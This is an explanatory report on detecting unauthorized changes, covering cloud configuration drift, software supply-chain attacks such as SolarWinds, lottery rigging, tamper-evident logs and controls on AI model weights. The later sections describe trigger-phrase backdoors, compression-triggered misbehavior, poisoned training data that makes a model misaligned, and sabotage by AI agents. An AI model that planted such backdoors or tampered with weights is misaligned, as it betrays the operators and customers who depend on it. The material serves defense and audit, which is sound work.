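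### Where drift comes from

| Cause | Example | What an investigator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | An engineer opens a port during an outage | Whether an approval covers it, including a later emergency approval |
| Failed deployment | A server starts without its firewall rules, although the tool reports success | The deployment log, and other servers from the same release |
| Provider default | The provider fills in a value that the template left out | The provider's documentation, and similar resources |
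| Automatic scaling | A system grows from four servers to nine at a busy time | Whether nine is within the approved limits |
| Tampering | An intruder with a stolen password opens a port | Who really used the account, and what else it did |

Manual edits are common even among conscientious staff. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider, who said that engineers bypass the declared files to fix an outage quickly, to try out performance settings without writing code for each trial, and to switch on extra logging while they look for a fault. The drift remains because nobody copies the change back into the files.

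Some reported drift isn't a change. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, CloudFormation may report a difference if the template specifies 1024 MB and the live system reports 1 GB.

Drift can also arise when two approved tasks conflict. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents working on the same server. One is told to delete it permanently, and the other to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If the replacing agent deletes the server first, the other agent's attempt fails, so it keeps trying until the replacement appears and then deletes that. Both agents followed their instructions, but the replacement server is missing.

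A drift report is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct. It lists port 22 as open whether an engineer or an intruder opened it. To tell which, the investigator needs the provider's activity log, the approval records and often a conversation with the account's owner. Some drift is authorized, such as scaling within approved limits. A clean report is also little evidence that changes were authorized, because someone who adds a rule to the template without proper review creates no drift.

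### Sorting the reports, and checking the checker

Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a tool called tfdrift on 62 deliberate changes to a cloud system, of which 34 were automatic scaling and only 8 affected security. The tool ranks each difference by the kind of resource and setting involved. Showing only the top two of four ranks reduced the alerts from 62 to 17, and ignoring expected changes reduced them to 12. The tool still reported 7 of the 8 security changes. It missed a change to the software environment in which a small program ran, because it had given that change a middle rank.

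Eight security changes are too few for a reliable detection rate, and all took place in a test environment. Still, the missed change is a good reason to review low-ranked differences weekly instead of discarding them. The ranking doesn't account for approvals, so a bank would also benefit from matching differences to tickets.

The tool that checks for drift can be wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on diagnosing faults in cloud systems, sometimes with a tool that silently returned nothing. Its system, also called RIVA, must check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion. With a faulty tool, RIVA completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary agent. With working tools, the figures were 43.8% and 28%. Oddly, RIVA did better with a faulty tool, which suggests that the results are noisy. The agents used an open-weight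 model from 2025, so newer models may do better. It makes sense for people to check results in a second way too. For example, if a drift report lists port 22 as open, an engineer can try to connect to it from outside.

Yang and colleagues built NSync to automate the opposite repair. It uses the provider's activity log to identify manual changes, then updates the declared files to match. Across 372 test cases, its first attempt was correct 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent using the same model.

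Accepting NSync's updates without review is risky for a bank worried about unauthorized changes. NSync treats every change as one the organization wants to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the changes worth keeping from those that need reversing. A port that an intruder opened would therefore become part of the approved template and disappear from the next drift report. NSync also filters out temporary resources. This makes sense for updating a template, but an auditor would want to know about a server that someone started, used to copy customer data and deleted an hour later.

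### Resources the tool doesn't check

*Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, from Terraform's maker HashiCorp, warns that the tool can't detect drift in resources it doesn't manage. If a developer creates a server in the web console, it isn't in any of Terraform's files and doesn't appear in the drift report. Terraform also doesn't detect software that someone installs on a server it does manage.

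The provider's activity log covers part of this gap. Yang and colleagues point out that the web console, the command line and tools like Terraform all make changes through the provider's programming interface, where the log records them. The bank can search the log for newly created resources and check whether each one appears in its declared files. Installing software inside a server usually leaves no entry in the log, so the bank still needs file monitoring. GAO also has auditors examine how an organization finds components that don't belong in its systems (control CM.01.02.02).

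Drift detection can miss changes even to resources that a tool manages. According to AWS, CloudFormation checks only values that someone set explicitly. If the template leaves a setting at its default, CloudFormation won't report a change to it as drift. It also can't compare passwords or the source code of the small programs that AWS runs on demand.

The summary status can also mislead. CloudFormation marks an individual resource NOT_CHECKED if it doesn't support drift detection. But if no resource in a group supports it, the group's status is IN_SYNC, the same as for a group that passed every check. An auditor should therefore ask how many resources and which settings the tool compared.

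### When automatic correction erases the evidence

Suppose an intruder opens port 22 at 1:10 a.m. and copies customer records. At 2:00 a.m. the bank's tool finds the extra rule and deletes it. This closes the port, but the declared and actual states now match, so if the tool kept no record of the difference, nobody knows there was a break-in to investigate.

Even without a scheduled correction, the next routine release can reverse a manual change that nobody has examined, because Terraform treats its declared files as correct. An engineer can also lose evidence while checking for drift, because the refresh command overwrites Terraform's record of the system without displaying outside changes. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* instead recommends a "refresh-only" plan, which displays those changes first.

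The bank should have the tool save the difference before correcting it. A useful entry contains the approved value, the value found, the time, and the account that the activity log links to the change. The entry should be stored where the system's administrators can't edit it. If the bank plans to rebuild a server, it should copy the disk first.

Once the entry is safe, the tool can close an unexpected port immediately. A person should decide whether to correct memory or server capacity, because an automatic correction could undo an emergency repair. If the tool keeps correcting the same setting, the bank should find out who or what keeps changing it.

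### Knight Capital's eighth server

Drift can also occur when a change doesn't reach every server. In 2012, a Knight Capital technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers running SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1, and the old code was a function called Power Peg. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why the old code left on that server did so much damage.

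Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and determined when Power Peg should stop, and didn't test Power Peg again. Starting July 27, 2012, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions, and it lost $460 million on these positions.

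While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This activated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

| | Servers 1–7 | Server 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What Knight intended | New code | New code |
| When the market opened | New code | Old code with Power Peg |
| After the attempted repair | Old code with Power Peg | Old code with Power Peg |

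Comparing Knight's eight servers with one another before the market opened would have shown that one differed from the other seven. After the attempted repair, the same comparison would probably have found no difference, because all eight were running the old code. Comparing each server with the approved release would have exposed the problem both times. Because the servers were supposed to differ during the staged installation, Knight needed to make the comparison after the last stage and before trading began.

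The SEC concluded that Knight could have found the missed server if it had a written procedure for "a simple double-check". Knight's staff also didn't act on automated e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which began at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Power Peg was a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight had authorized the new code for all eight servers but failed to complete the change, and the SEC's findings describe no tampering. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on controlling access to the markets.

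### What an auditor does about drift

Control CM.02.03.01 in GAO's manual covers deviations from approved settings. The auditor:

1. Asks staff how they find and handle deviations, and reads the relevant policies.
2. Watches them do it.
3. Checks that any automated tool has suitable settings and alerts the right people.
4. Selects deviations that the organization found, and checks whether it dealt with each one in good time.
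5. Inspects the live settings of selected items and compares them with the approved ones.

For step 4, GAO lists three acceptable responses: changing the live setting through the organization's formal change process, putting the problem into a tracked repair plan, or approving the deviation and accepting the risk. Approval is the easiest to abuse, since a signature can make any deviation acceptable on paper. The auditor should check who signed, whether that person understood the risk, and whether the approval has an end date.

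Only step 5 can find a deviation the organization missed. Suppose the bank's tool reported 30 deviations last quarter and the staff resolved them all promptly. If the auditor inspects 20 live firewall rules and finds an unapproved one that the tool never reported, the tool has a coverage gap. As when testing a list of changes, the auditor should select from the live system, here the cloud provider's list of rules, and not from the bank's template.

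The approved settings need checking as well. Under a related control, CM.01.04.01, GAO has auditors consider whether the right senior official approved them and whether anyone has reviewed them recently. If the bank's template has allowed remote logins from anywhere since 2019, the live firewall can match it and still be unsafe.

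## What if the approved release process itself delivers the unauthorized change?

An approved program can be unsafe, just as an approved firewall template can. Reconciliation, file hashes and drift checks all compare production with the release process's output. If someone corrupts the build (the step that turns source code into a program), they can all still pass.

Suppose the bank's rounding repair goes through review, and malware on the build server then adds a line that diverts fractions of a cent. Reviewers could not have seen that line because it is never in the repository. The release has a ticket, and the release manager records the finished program's hash as the approved one. The file monitor therefore accepts the altered program and will raise an alert if anybody removes the malicious code.

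### SolarWinds and the altered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders had been in the company's systems for at least nine months when they tested, in October 2019, whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed. By February 2020 they were inserting a backdoor later named Sunburst, which gave them a hidden way into customers' systems. SolarWinds then digitally signed the altered program and sent it out through its normal updates, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

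A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Orion's signature was genuine, so it correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since signing, but it couldn't show what had happened before then.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had changed its code inside the automated build environment, not in the source repository. According to the technical analysis in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, they also took care to keep the builds from failing, since a failed build might have alerted the developers. A customer who compared the installed program with the official release would have found a match, and a SolarWinds engineer who checked the repository against approved changes would have found nothing wrong. To expose the backdoor by comparison, someone would have had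 to rebuild Orion from the repository on a machine the intruders didn't control and compare the result with the release.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor much less directly. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that the investigation began with an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked this one and learned that the employee had no new phone. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they converted the Orion software back into human-readable code and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020, about nine months after the first affected release.

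Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, because some never installed it, others ran it without internet access, and the intruders pursued only a few of the rest.

### The lottery machines

Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, Eddie Tipton worked for the supplier. He wrote software for the Multi-State Lottery Association (MUSL), which built the computers that drew Wisconsin's winning numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes a modified file that made the numbers predictable when the drawing took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.

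Only four of the about 314 drawings held between December 29, 2007, and December 29, 2010, at two a week, met these conditions. Anyone who tested the machines on an ordinary day would have seen random numbers. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes played numbers Tipton had given him for the first of the four drawings and won a $2 million jackpot, which paid $783,257.72 as a lump sum after tax.

MUSL would have submitted its code for outside verification before Wisconsin used the machines, but the modified file was not the one it had submitted. NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* also reports that the rigged code was installed after a lottery security firm had approved the generator. Tipton had plenty of opportunity to change the code, since he helped deliver the machines in 2004, sometimes had remote access to maintain them, and helped update their software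 in late 2007.

Rhodes told investigators that Tipton described compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and substituting a file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. Rhodes was an accomplice recalling what Tipton had told him, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, the file would have passed a check of its size and checksum. Rhodes also understood that the rigged code would spread whenever someone copied the software to another machine, so comparing the lottery's machines with one another could have failed to reveal it too.

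A byte-by-byte comparison with the verified file would have shown the difference, and so would a strong hash. Investigators eventually made that comparison and reported the result in January 2016, eight years after the first rigged drawing in Wisconsin. They also recreated the conditions of all four drawings on the original machines and got the same numbers. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, so a working random generator would have had about a 1 in 14 million chance of repeating even one of the results.

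An unclaimed ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa led investigators to Tipton. A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), an interview with the prosecutor, recounts that a lawyer claimed the prize after eleven months but couldn't describe the buyer in the shop's security video. Another lawyer then claimed it for an anonymous trust in Belize. When the state released the video in 2014, people recognized Tipton's voice. The other MUSL machines that investigators found from that period had been wiped when they were retired, but Wisconsin had kept its machines intact in locked storage.

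An Iowa court convicted Tipton in 2015, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of delays in the investigation, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. In June 2017 he pleaded guilty to the Wisconsin charges (Boshart, 2017) and, later that month, to ongoing criminal conduct in Iowa. He told the Iowa court that he had written code that let him predict winning numbers, according to the Daily Herald's *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*.

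### What a signed build record proves

A signature on a program shows who released it. Provenance is a signed record of how the program was made, like the one Google's build system produces. If a developer builds a program on her own laptop and uploads it as an official release, it won't have a valid record from the build service. An organization can attach a similar record to a file of model weights.

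A provenance record is only as reliable as the service that signs it. With control of the build server, the SolarWinds intruders could have made it issue a false record with a valid signature, pairing the correct source version with the hash of the altered program.

A framework called SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how hard such records are to falsify. Version 1.2, from late 2025, has three build levels above zero:

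| Build level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the program was built | Anyone who can edit the record can falsify it |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | A malicious build may be able to reach the signing key or interfere with another build |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Someone who controls the service itself can falsify the record |

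SLSA version 1.2 also sets levels for how source code is handled, the highest of which requires review by two people. No build level requires anyone to repeat the build. A supplier that advertises "SLSA Level 3" is therefore making a claim about its build service, and customers must still decide whether to trust the people who run it.

A related tool, in-toto, checks the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, who may perform it, and which files pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Before installing the program, the customer's software checks that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next.

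Suppose the bank's reviewed source file has a hash that begins 3e91, but the build record shows an input whose hash begins a70c. The check fails because someone replaced the file between review and build. But if malware swaps the file after the build server has recorded its input, both hashes will begin 3e91 and the check will pass. In-toto can detect tampering between steps, but not always tampering within one. To help detect the latter, the plan can require several parties to perform the same step and get the same output.

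Separate control of the signing key mainly helps detect files signed outside planned releases. If the key sits on the build server, an intruder there can sign any file at any time. If another team keeps it in a secure device, the intruder has to send each file through that team, which can log every request and match it to a planned release. However, the altered Orion was a planned release, so a signing team that approved whatever came from the build server would have signed it. The team also needs evidence about the file that doesn't come from the build server.

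### Building the program twice

The best evidence that a release matches its source code is a second build, made by a different party on a separate machine. If the two builds produce identical files, an intruder could have tampered with the release during compilation only by corrupting both builds in the same way.

This requires a reproducible build, one that gives the same output every time from the same source, tools and instructions. Many builds are not reproducible. A compiler may write the current time into the program, so builds at 10:02 and 10:03 have different hashes even though they work identically. The order in which files are listed or the name of their folder can also change the hash. Engineers keep these details constant, for instance by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time. If some differences remain, staff get used to mismatches and may dismiss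 one caused by an unauthorized change.

After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. An intruder now has to repeat the attack in all three. The new process also records every build step in detail, and SolarWinds released parts of the system as open source, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds details 'next generation' software development process*.

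A matching rebuild proves that the program came from a particular source with particular tools, but not that the source is harmless. If the lottery's auditor had rebuilt the software from the verified source, the result would have differed from Tipton's file. But a rebuild from source code that Tipton supplied for the audit, with his changes in it, would have reproduced the rigged file. The auditor therefore has to get the source from whoever approved it. Watching the supplier compile the code isn't enough, because a camera can't show which files the compiler reads.

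### One program from source to server

With these defences in place, the rounding repair would reach the bank's server like this:

| Step | Evidence | Whom the bank trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes the repair and a colleague approves it | An approved source version | At least one of the two |
| The repository stores it | The hash of that version | Repository administrators |
| The bank's build service compiles it | A program and its provenance | The build team |
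| An outside contractor compiles the same source | A second hash | The contractor |
| The signing team compares the two hashes and signs | A signature | The holders of the key |
| A log records the release | A log entry | The log's operator, and outsiders who watch it |
| The server checks the evidence before starting the program | A decision to run or refuse | Whoever controls the check, and the server's administrators |

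The bank also trusts the suppliers of its compiler and of any outside code in the program.

If malware corrupts the bank's build service, the contractor's hash won't match and the signing team will refuse to sign. If a member of the signing team signs a file that neither builder produced, the server can still catch it if it checks the builders' records as well as the signature. Google's deploy-time check similarly covers how a program was built as well as who wants to run it. The last row is harder to protect because an administrator with root access may be able to switch off the check, so the bank still needs to monitor the server's files.

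### How a log can reveal its own alteration

The log in the sixth row is useful only if its operator can't rewrite it undetected. A tamper-evident log links each entry to all the earlier ones by using the previous entry's hash to compute the next hash.

A toy version starts with 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous result by 7, adds the release number, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the bank installs releases 41, 66 and 43, and nobody approved release 66. An administrator later wants to hide release 66, either by changing its entry to 42 or by deleting it.

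| Entry | Original log | 66 changed to 42 | 66 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 × 7 + 41 = **41** | 0 × 7 + 41 = **41** | 0 × 7 + 41 = **41** |
| Second | 41 × 7 + 66 = **353** | 41 × 7 + 42 = **329** | 41 × 7 + 43 = **330** |
| Third | 353 × 7 + 43 = 2,514, so **514** | 329 × 7 + 43 = 2,346, so **346** | |

Anyone who knows the original log ended in 514 can see that the other two versions are false. But this toy hash is easy to cheat. If the administrator changes the second entry to 42 and the third to 211, the result is 329 × 7 + 211 = 2,514, and the log ends in 514 again. Finding such a substitute is impractical with a real hash function.

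Large logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a single chain. Each pair of entries shares a hash, each pair of those hashes shares another, and so on up to one value at the top. Someone can then confirm that a log of a million entries includes a particular release by checking about 20 hashes instead of recalculating a million.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

An auditor who sees only the altered log, which ends in 346, can recalculate every line and find no error. The administrator could also delete the third entry of the original, leaving a valid two-entry log that ends in 353. Either change can be detected only if somebody outside the administrator's control has kept the number 514.

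At regular intervals, the log's operator sends the latest value to several independent organizations, called witnesses. Each witness checks that the new log extends the one it last saw, with nothing removed or changed, and then signs the value. The bank's servers accept a release only if enough witnesses have signed. Witnesses also make it hard for the operator to show the auditor one log and the servers another, since an honest witness won't sign two conflicting versions.

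As with scheduled file scans, the interval between signatures matters. If the witnesses sign once a day, at midnight, an operator can add an entry at 9 a.m. and remove it at 5 p.m. without contradicting anything the witnesses have seen.

Witnesses can't detect an event that was never logged. If an administrator copies a program straight onto the server without recording it, the hashes still agree and the witnesses sign as usual. The bank can reduce this gap by having the server refuse any program without a witnessed log entry, although someone who can disable that check can still run an unlogged program.

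A logged release can still be unsafe. SolarWinds would have logged the altered Orion like any other version. The log would have helped afterwards by showing exactly which releases to examine, and it can help expose a supplier that sends one customer a special version.

### Does all this only move the trust elsewhere?

A sceptic could object that the bank used to trust its build team and now trusts a contractor, a signing team, several witnesses and a compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made a famous version of this point in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, which Schneier on Security recalls in connection with SolarWinds. Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor into the login program. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds the code that inserts the backdoor. The source code of both the compiler and the login program looks clean. If the bank and its contractor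 both use that compiler, they will get identical programs containing the same backdoor.

As Thompson argued, inspecting source code isn't enough, but a second compiler helps. In computer scientist David A. Wheeler's method, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been corrupted and its build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's executable. To defeat the test, an attacker would also have to corrupt the unrelated compiler in a compatible way.

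The bank still has to trust people, but no longer has to trust any single one of them completely. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one builder, and that these chances are independent. The bank can choose how many builders must agree before it releases a program:

| Rule | Chance the intruder can release an altered program | Chance the intruder can block a release |
|---|---|---|
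| One builder | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three builders must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three builders to agree makes tampering a hundred times less likely than relying on one, but it also lets an intruder who controls any one of them block an urgent repair. A bank might therefore release a program when two builders agree, and still investigate whenever the third does not.

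These figures depend heavily on the builders being independent of one another. If all three use the same compiler, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has corrupted it, the chance of an altered release is at least 5% under any of the rules. An administrator who can log in to all three build services creates the same problem.

An auditor can test this by finding the smallest group of people who could get an unapproved change into production without detection. The number of steps is a poor guide to this risk. Wisconsin's lottery had outside verification and held security audits twice a year, some of which Tipton attended. But he wrote the software, updated it and, if Rhodes is right, compiled it for the auditor, so the smallest group was one person.

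## How can unauthorized changes to model weights be prevented and detected?

Once investigators had Tipton's rigged lottery file, they could read the code and find the dates on which it made the numbers predictable. Nobody can read an AI model that way, because its behavior depends on billions of weights, none of which stands for a rule such as "waive this customer's fee".

Suppose the bank runs its own AI assistant, which answers questions about savings accounts and can waive small fees. The bank downloaded an open model with 70 billion weights and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own account terms. At two bytes per weight, the fine-tuned model takes up 140 GB, split into four files of 35 GB each.

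### What carries over from software

A server stores weights as ordinary files, so most of the earlier controls still work. The bank can limit who may write to the folder of released models, require two people to approve each release, and record and sign the files' hashes. Hashing such large files is quick enough to do routinely. At 500 MB a second, 140 GB takes 280 seconds, or 70 seconds if the computer hashes the four files at once.

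The bank also needs a release register that lists every approved version, its hash, its approvers and the servers that should be running it now. As with ordinary programs, the bank can use the register to find a server that has gone back to an old version.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out similar controls for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the code, developers keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. They explicitly authorize the people and software that can access the weights, and check those authorizations at least every six months. They also run background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably get, permission to read or write the weights.

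Change control requires separate permissions for reading and writing weights. An engineer who tests the assistant has to read its weights, but almost nobody has to overwrite a released model. Training jobs have to write new weights, so the bank can give them a separate folder and let only the release service copy approved files into production. The same applies to AI agents that run training jobs. The EU code counts sabotage by AI models among insider threats. An agent that can't write to the release folder or the register can't replace a released model on its own.

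### Why a reviewer can't read the change

When a developer fixes the rounding fault, her colleague sees one changed line, but fine-tuning can slightly change nearly all of the assistant's 70 billion weights. A reviewer reading one weight a second would need more than 2,200 years to read them all, and still wouldn't know how the assistant's answers had changed. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that looking at weights can't show whether a model is malicious, and that people find out only when they run it.

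An approver therefore has to rely on evidence about the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives a fact about it, such as a test score. Each claim names the party that vouches for it, and the recipient decides whether to trust that party.

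For the bank's assistant, the approver would check that the training record lists the approved data, code and starting model, and that the test report includes the hash of the exact files awaiting release. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved copies of the model at different stages, and three of them might be in folders called "version 5". A report that "version 5 passed" doesn't show which checkpoint the testers used.

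Tests can also miss a change, as they did with the lottery machines. Someone could train the assistant to waive every fee when a customer types a certain phrase. If one random test question in a million would trigger this, 10,000 random questions would have only about a 1% chance of exposing it.

Building a program twice gave the best evidence that it matched its source. The equivalent for a model is to train it twice, which doubles the cost, and the two runs usually produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training involves an enormous number of additions spread over many processors, and their order can vary from run to run.

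### A release record for the bank's assistant

Version 5 of the assistant consists of six files:

| File | Size | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 35 GB | 4b17 |
| Weights, part 2 | 35 GB | d0c2 |
| Weights, part 3 | 35 GB | 86fa |
| Weights, part 4 | 35 GB | 1e39 |
| Configuration, which describes how the weights fit together | 2 KB | a5d8 |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads | 9 MB | 73b0 |

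The bank signs the whole list instead of each file. If it signed each file separately, someone could combine parts 1 to 3 of version 5 with part 4 of version 4, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested that combination. The bank also computes a hash of the list, called the root hash, which identifies the complete model. Here it begins c81f, and a change to any of the six files would change it.

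The bank doesn't run these files directly, however. It runs a compressed copy with a small add-on, and the release record needs an entry for each:

| Root hash begins | Contents | Made from | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| c81f | Full model | The downloaded model and approved data set 12 | All tests |
| 07ae | Compressed copy | c81f, using version 2.3 of a conversion tool with recorded settings | All tests again |
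| b952 | Add-on for mortgage questions | Training on c81f with approved data set 15 | All tests, while attached to 07ae |

If the test report mentions only c81f, the bank has tested a model that its customers never use.

### Why the compressed copy needs its own tests

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it needs less memory. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the assistant shrinks from 140 GB to roughly 35 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In a toy version, these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and the conversion tool rounds each weight to the nearest one:

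| Original weight | Compressed weight |
|---|---|
| 0.4137 | 0.4 |
| −0.2719 | −0.3 |
| 0.0482 | 0.0 |

Converting a model's weights changes the stored numbers, and therefore the hash, even when the conversion is done properly. The original's hash therefore can't be used to verify that the converted copy is genuine.

Rounding can also change an answer. Suppose the toy model scores a request by multiplying its three features by the three weights and adding the results, and refuses if the score is above zero. For a request with features 2, 3 and 1, the original model's score is 2 × 0.4137 − 3 × 0.2719 + 1 × 0.0482 = 0.0599, so it refuses. The compressed model's score is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0 = −0.1, so it complies. Most answers from a well-made copy stay much the same, but the bank can find the exceptions only by testing the copy. An insider could also adjust the original so that it passes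 every test and misbehaves only after compression.

Quantization is easier for an auditor to repeat than training because it takes much less compute. A second team can often run the same tool on c81f with the same settings and get a file identical to 07ae. This confirms that 07ae came from c81f, just as a reproducible build confirms that a program came from its source code.

### How a small adapter changes a large model

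The mortgage add-on is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model without altering its original files. In a common design, the adapter stores two narrow tables of numbers for each large table in the model. Multiplying the narrow tables together gives a correction for every number in the large one. A large table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers, while two narrow tables of 8,192 by 16 contain a total of 262,144, or 0.4% as many.

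An engineer who attaches an unapproved adapter can change the assistant's answers while the hashes of all the original files still match. A monitor that watches only the large files will miss this. The bank has to record which adapters each server has loaded and check that combination against the register. Two approved adapters may behave unexpectedly together, so testing each one separately doesn't cover their combined use. Permanently merging an adapter into the model creates a new set of weights, which has a new hash and needs a new entry in the register.

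### A common format for signing models

The bank could design its own signed list, but then outsiders would need special software to check it. OpenSSF published a common format in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The signing program computes a hash for each file in the model's folder. For extremely large files, it can hash portions separately.
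2. It puts the file names and hashes into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. It signs the list and saves it with the signature in a separate file. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the method works with any model format.
4. The recipient's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from a trusted party. It then recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the list.

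The signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore because the signer has no permanent key that could be stolen.

Checking the signer's identity matters as much as checking the hashes, because an impostor can sign its own files. Maruseac says that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face appear to offer Meta's Llama models. One is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that a familiar name is weak evidence of who published a model.

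A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has its upload software sign a model as the owner uploads it, so the signature would also cover any changes an insider made between training and upload. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible, and sees value in a second signature at publication. The bank can compare the two lists and investigate any difference.

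The coalition also advises recipients to check a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it, in case someone replaces the files in between. Maruseac hopes model-loading software will eventually run this check itself and refuse to load a model that fails. Until then, the bank has to add the check to its own startup process. The check won't detect changes to the weights in memory once the assistant is running.

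As of July 2026, each OpenSSF signature file could hold only one kind of claim. The bank would need separate files to record that 07ae passed its tests and that it came from c81f, and a model with a long history could need dozens. OpenSSF plans to combine such claims in version 2. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could then delete a line. A supplier might, for example, remove the result of a failed test, so the combined file needs a way to show that a claim is missing.

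### Three ways to tamper with a model

| Method | Example | Does the running model match the release record? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping an approved file | An administrator replaces version 5 with an altered copy | No |
| Altering the model during training | An engineer edits a checkpoint halfway through | Yes |
| Corrupting the training data | Someone plants misleading examples before the bank approves the data | Yes |

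Comparing the running model with the release record detects only the swap. The other two changes happen before the bank records the approved hash, so the hash matches the compromised model. SolarWinds had the same problem when it signed the altered Orion software.

Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint. The training job then restarted from the corrupted checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. An organization can hash each checkpoint as the job saves it and check the hash before restarting, which would expose an edit made in between. But if the saboteur changes the training code or settings instead, the job produces an altered checkpoint and records a valid hash for it. The organization also needs to review the training code, limit who can access a running job and keep logs that those people can't edit. It could also repeat a short stretch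 of training and compare the results. Even runs without tampering differ slightly, so this could reveal a large alteration but might miss a subtle one.

Corrupted training data is harder still to guard against, because it can get in even when everyone follows the process correctly. A hash of the data set shows that the training job used the data the bank approved, but not that the data was harmless. The EU code calls on developers to check training data for signs of tampering, and such checks can find crude changes. However, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The bank should therefore record where its data came from and who could edit it, and test the finished model regardless of the screening results.

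If someone altered the training data after approval, the resulting model is an unauthorized change because the bank never authorized training on that data, and the data set's hash will differ from that of the approved version. If someone altered the data before approval, the bank did authorize the model, but on the basis of false information.

### What developers publish about changes to weights

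Public safety policies often treat weight security as a matter of who can access the weights. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared policies from 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper defines weight security as measures to keep unauthorized actors from accessing the weights. This definition doesn't mention modification, and it leaves out an engineer who is allowed to access the weights but changes them without approval.

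Controls against theft only partly protect model weights from unauthorized changes. Limits on outgoing data can slow or reveal theft, because a thief has to move a large file out of the company, but they don't catch an insider who overwrites the file or adds a small adapter, because no data leaves. Encryption protects stored weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from an engineer whose job includes decrypting them.

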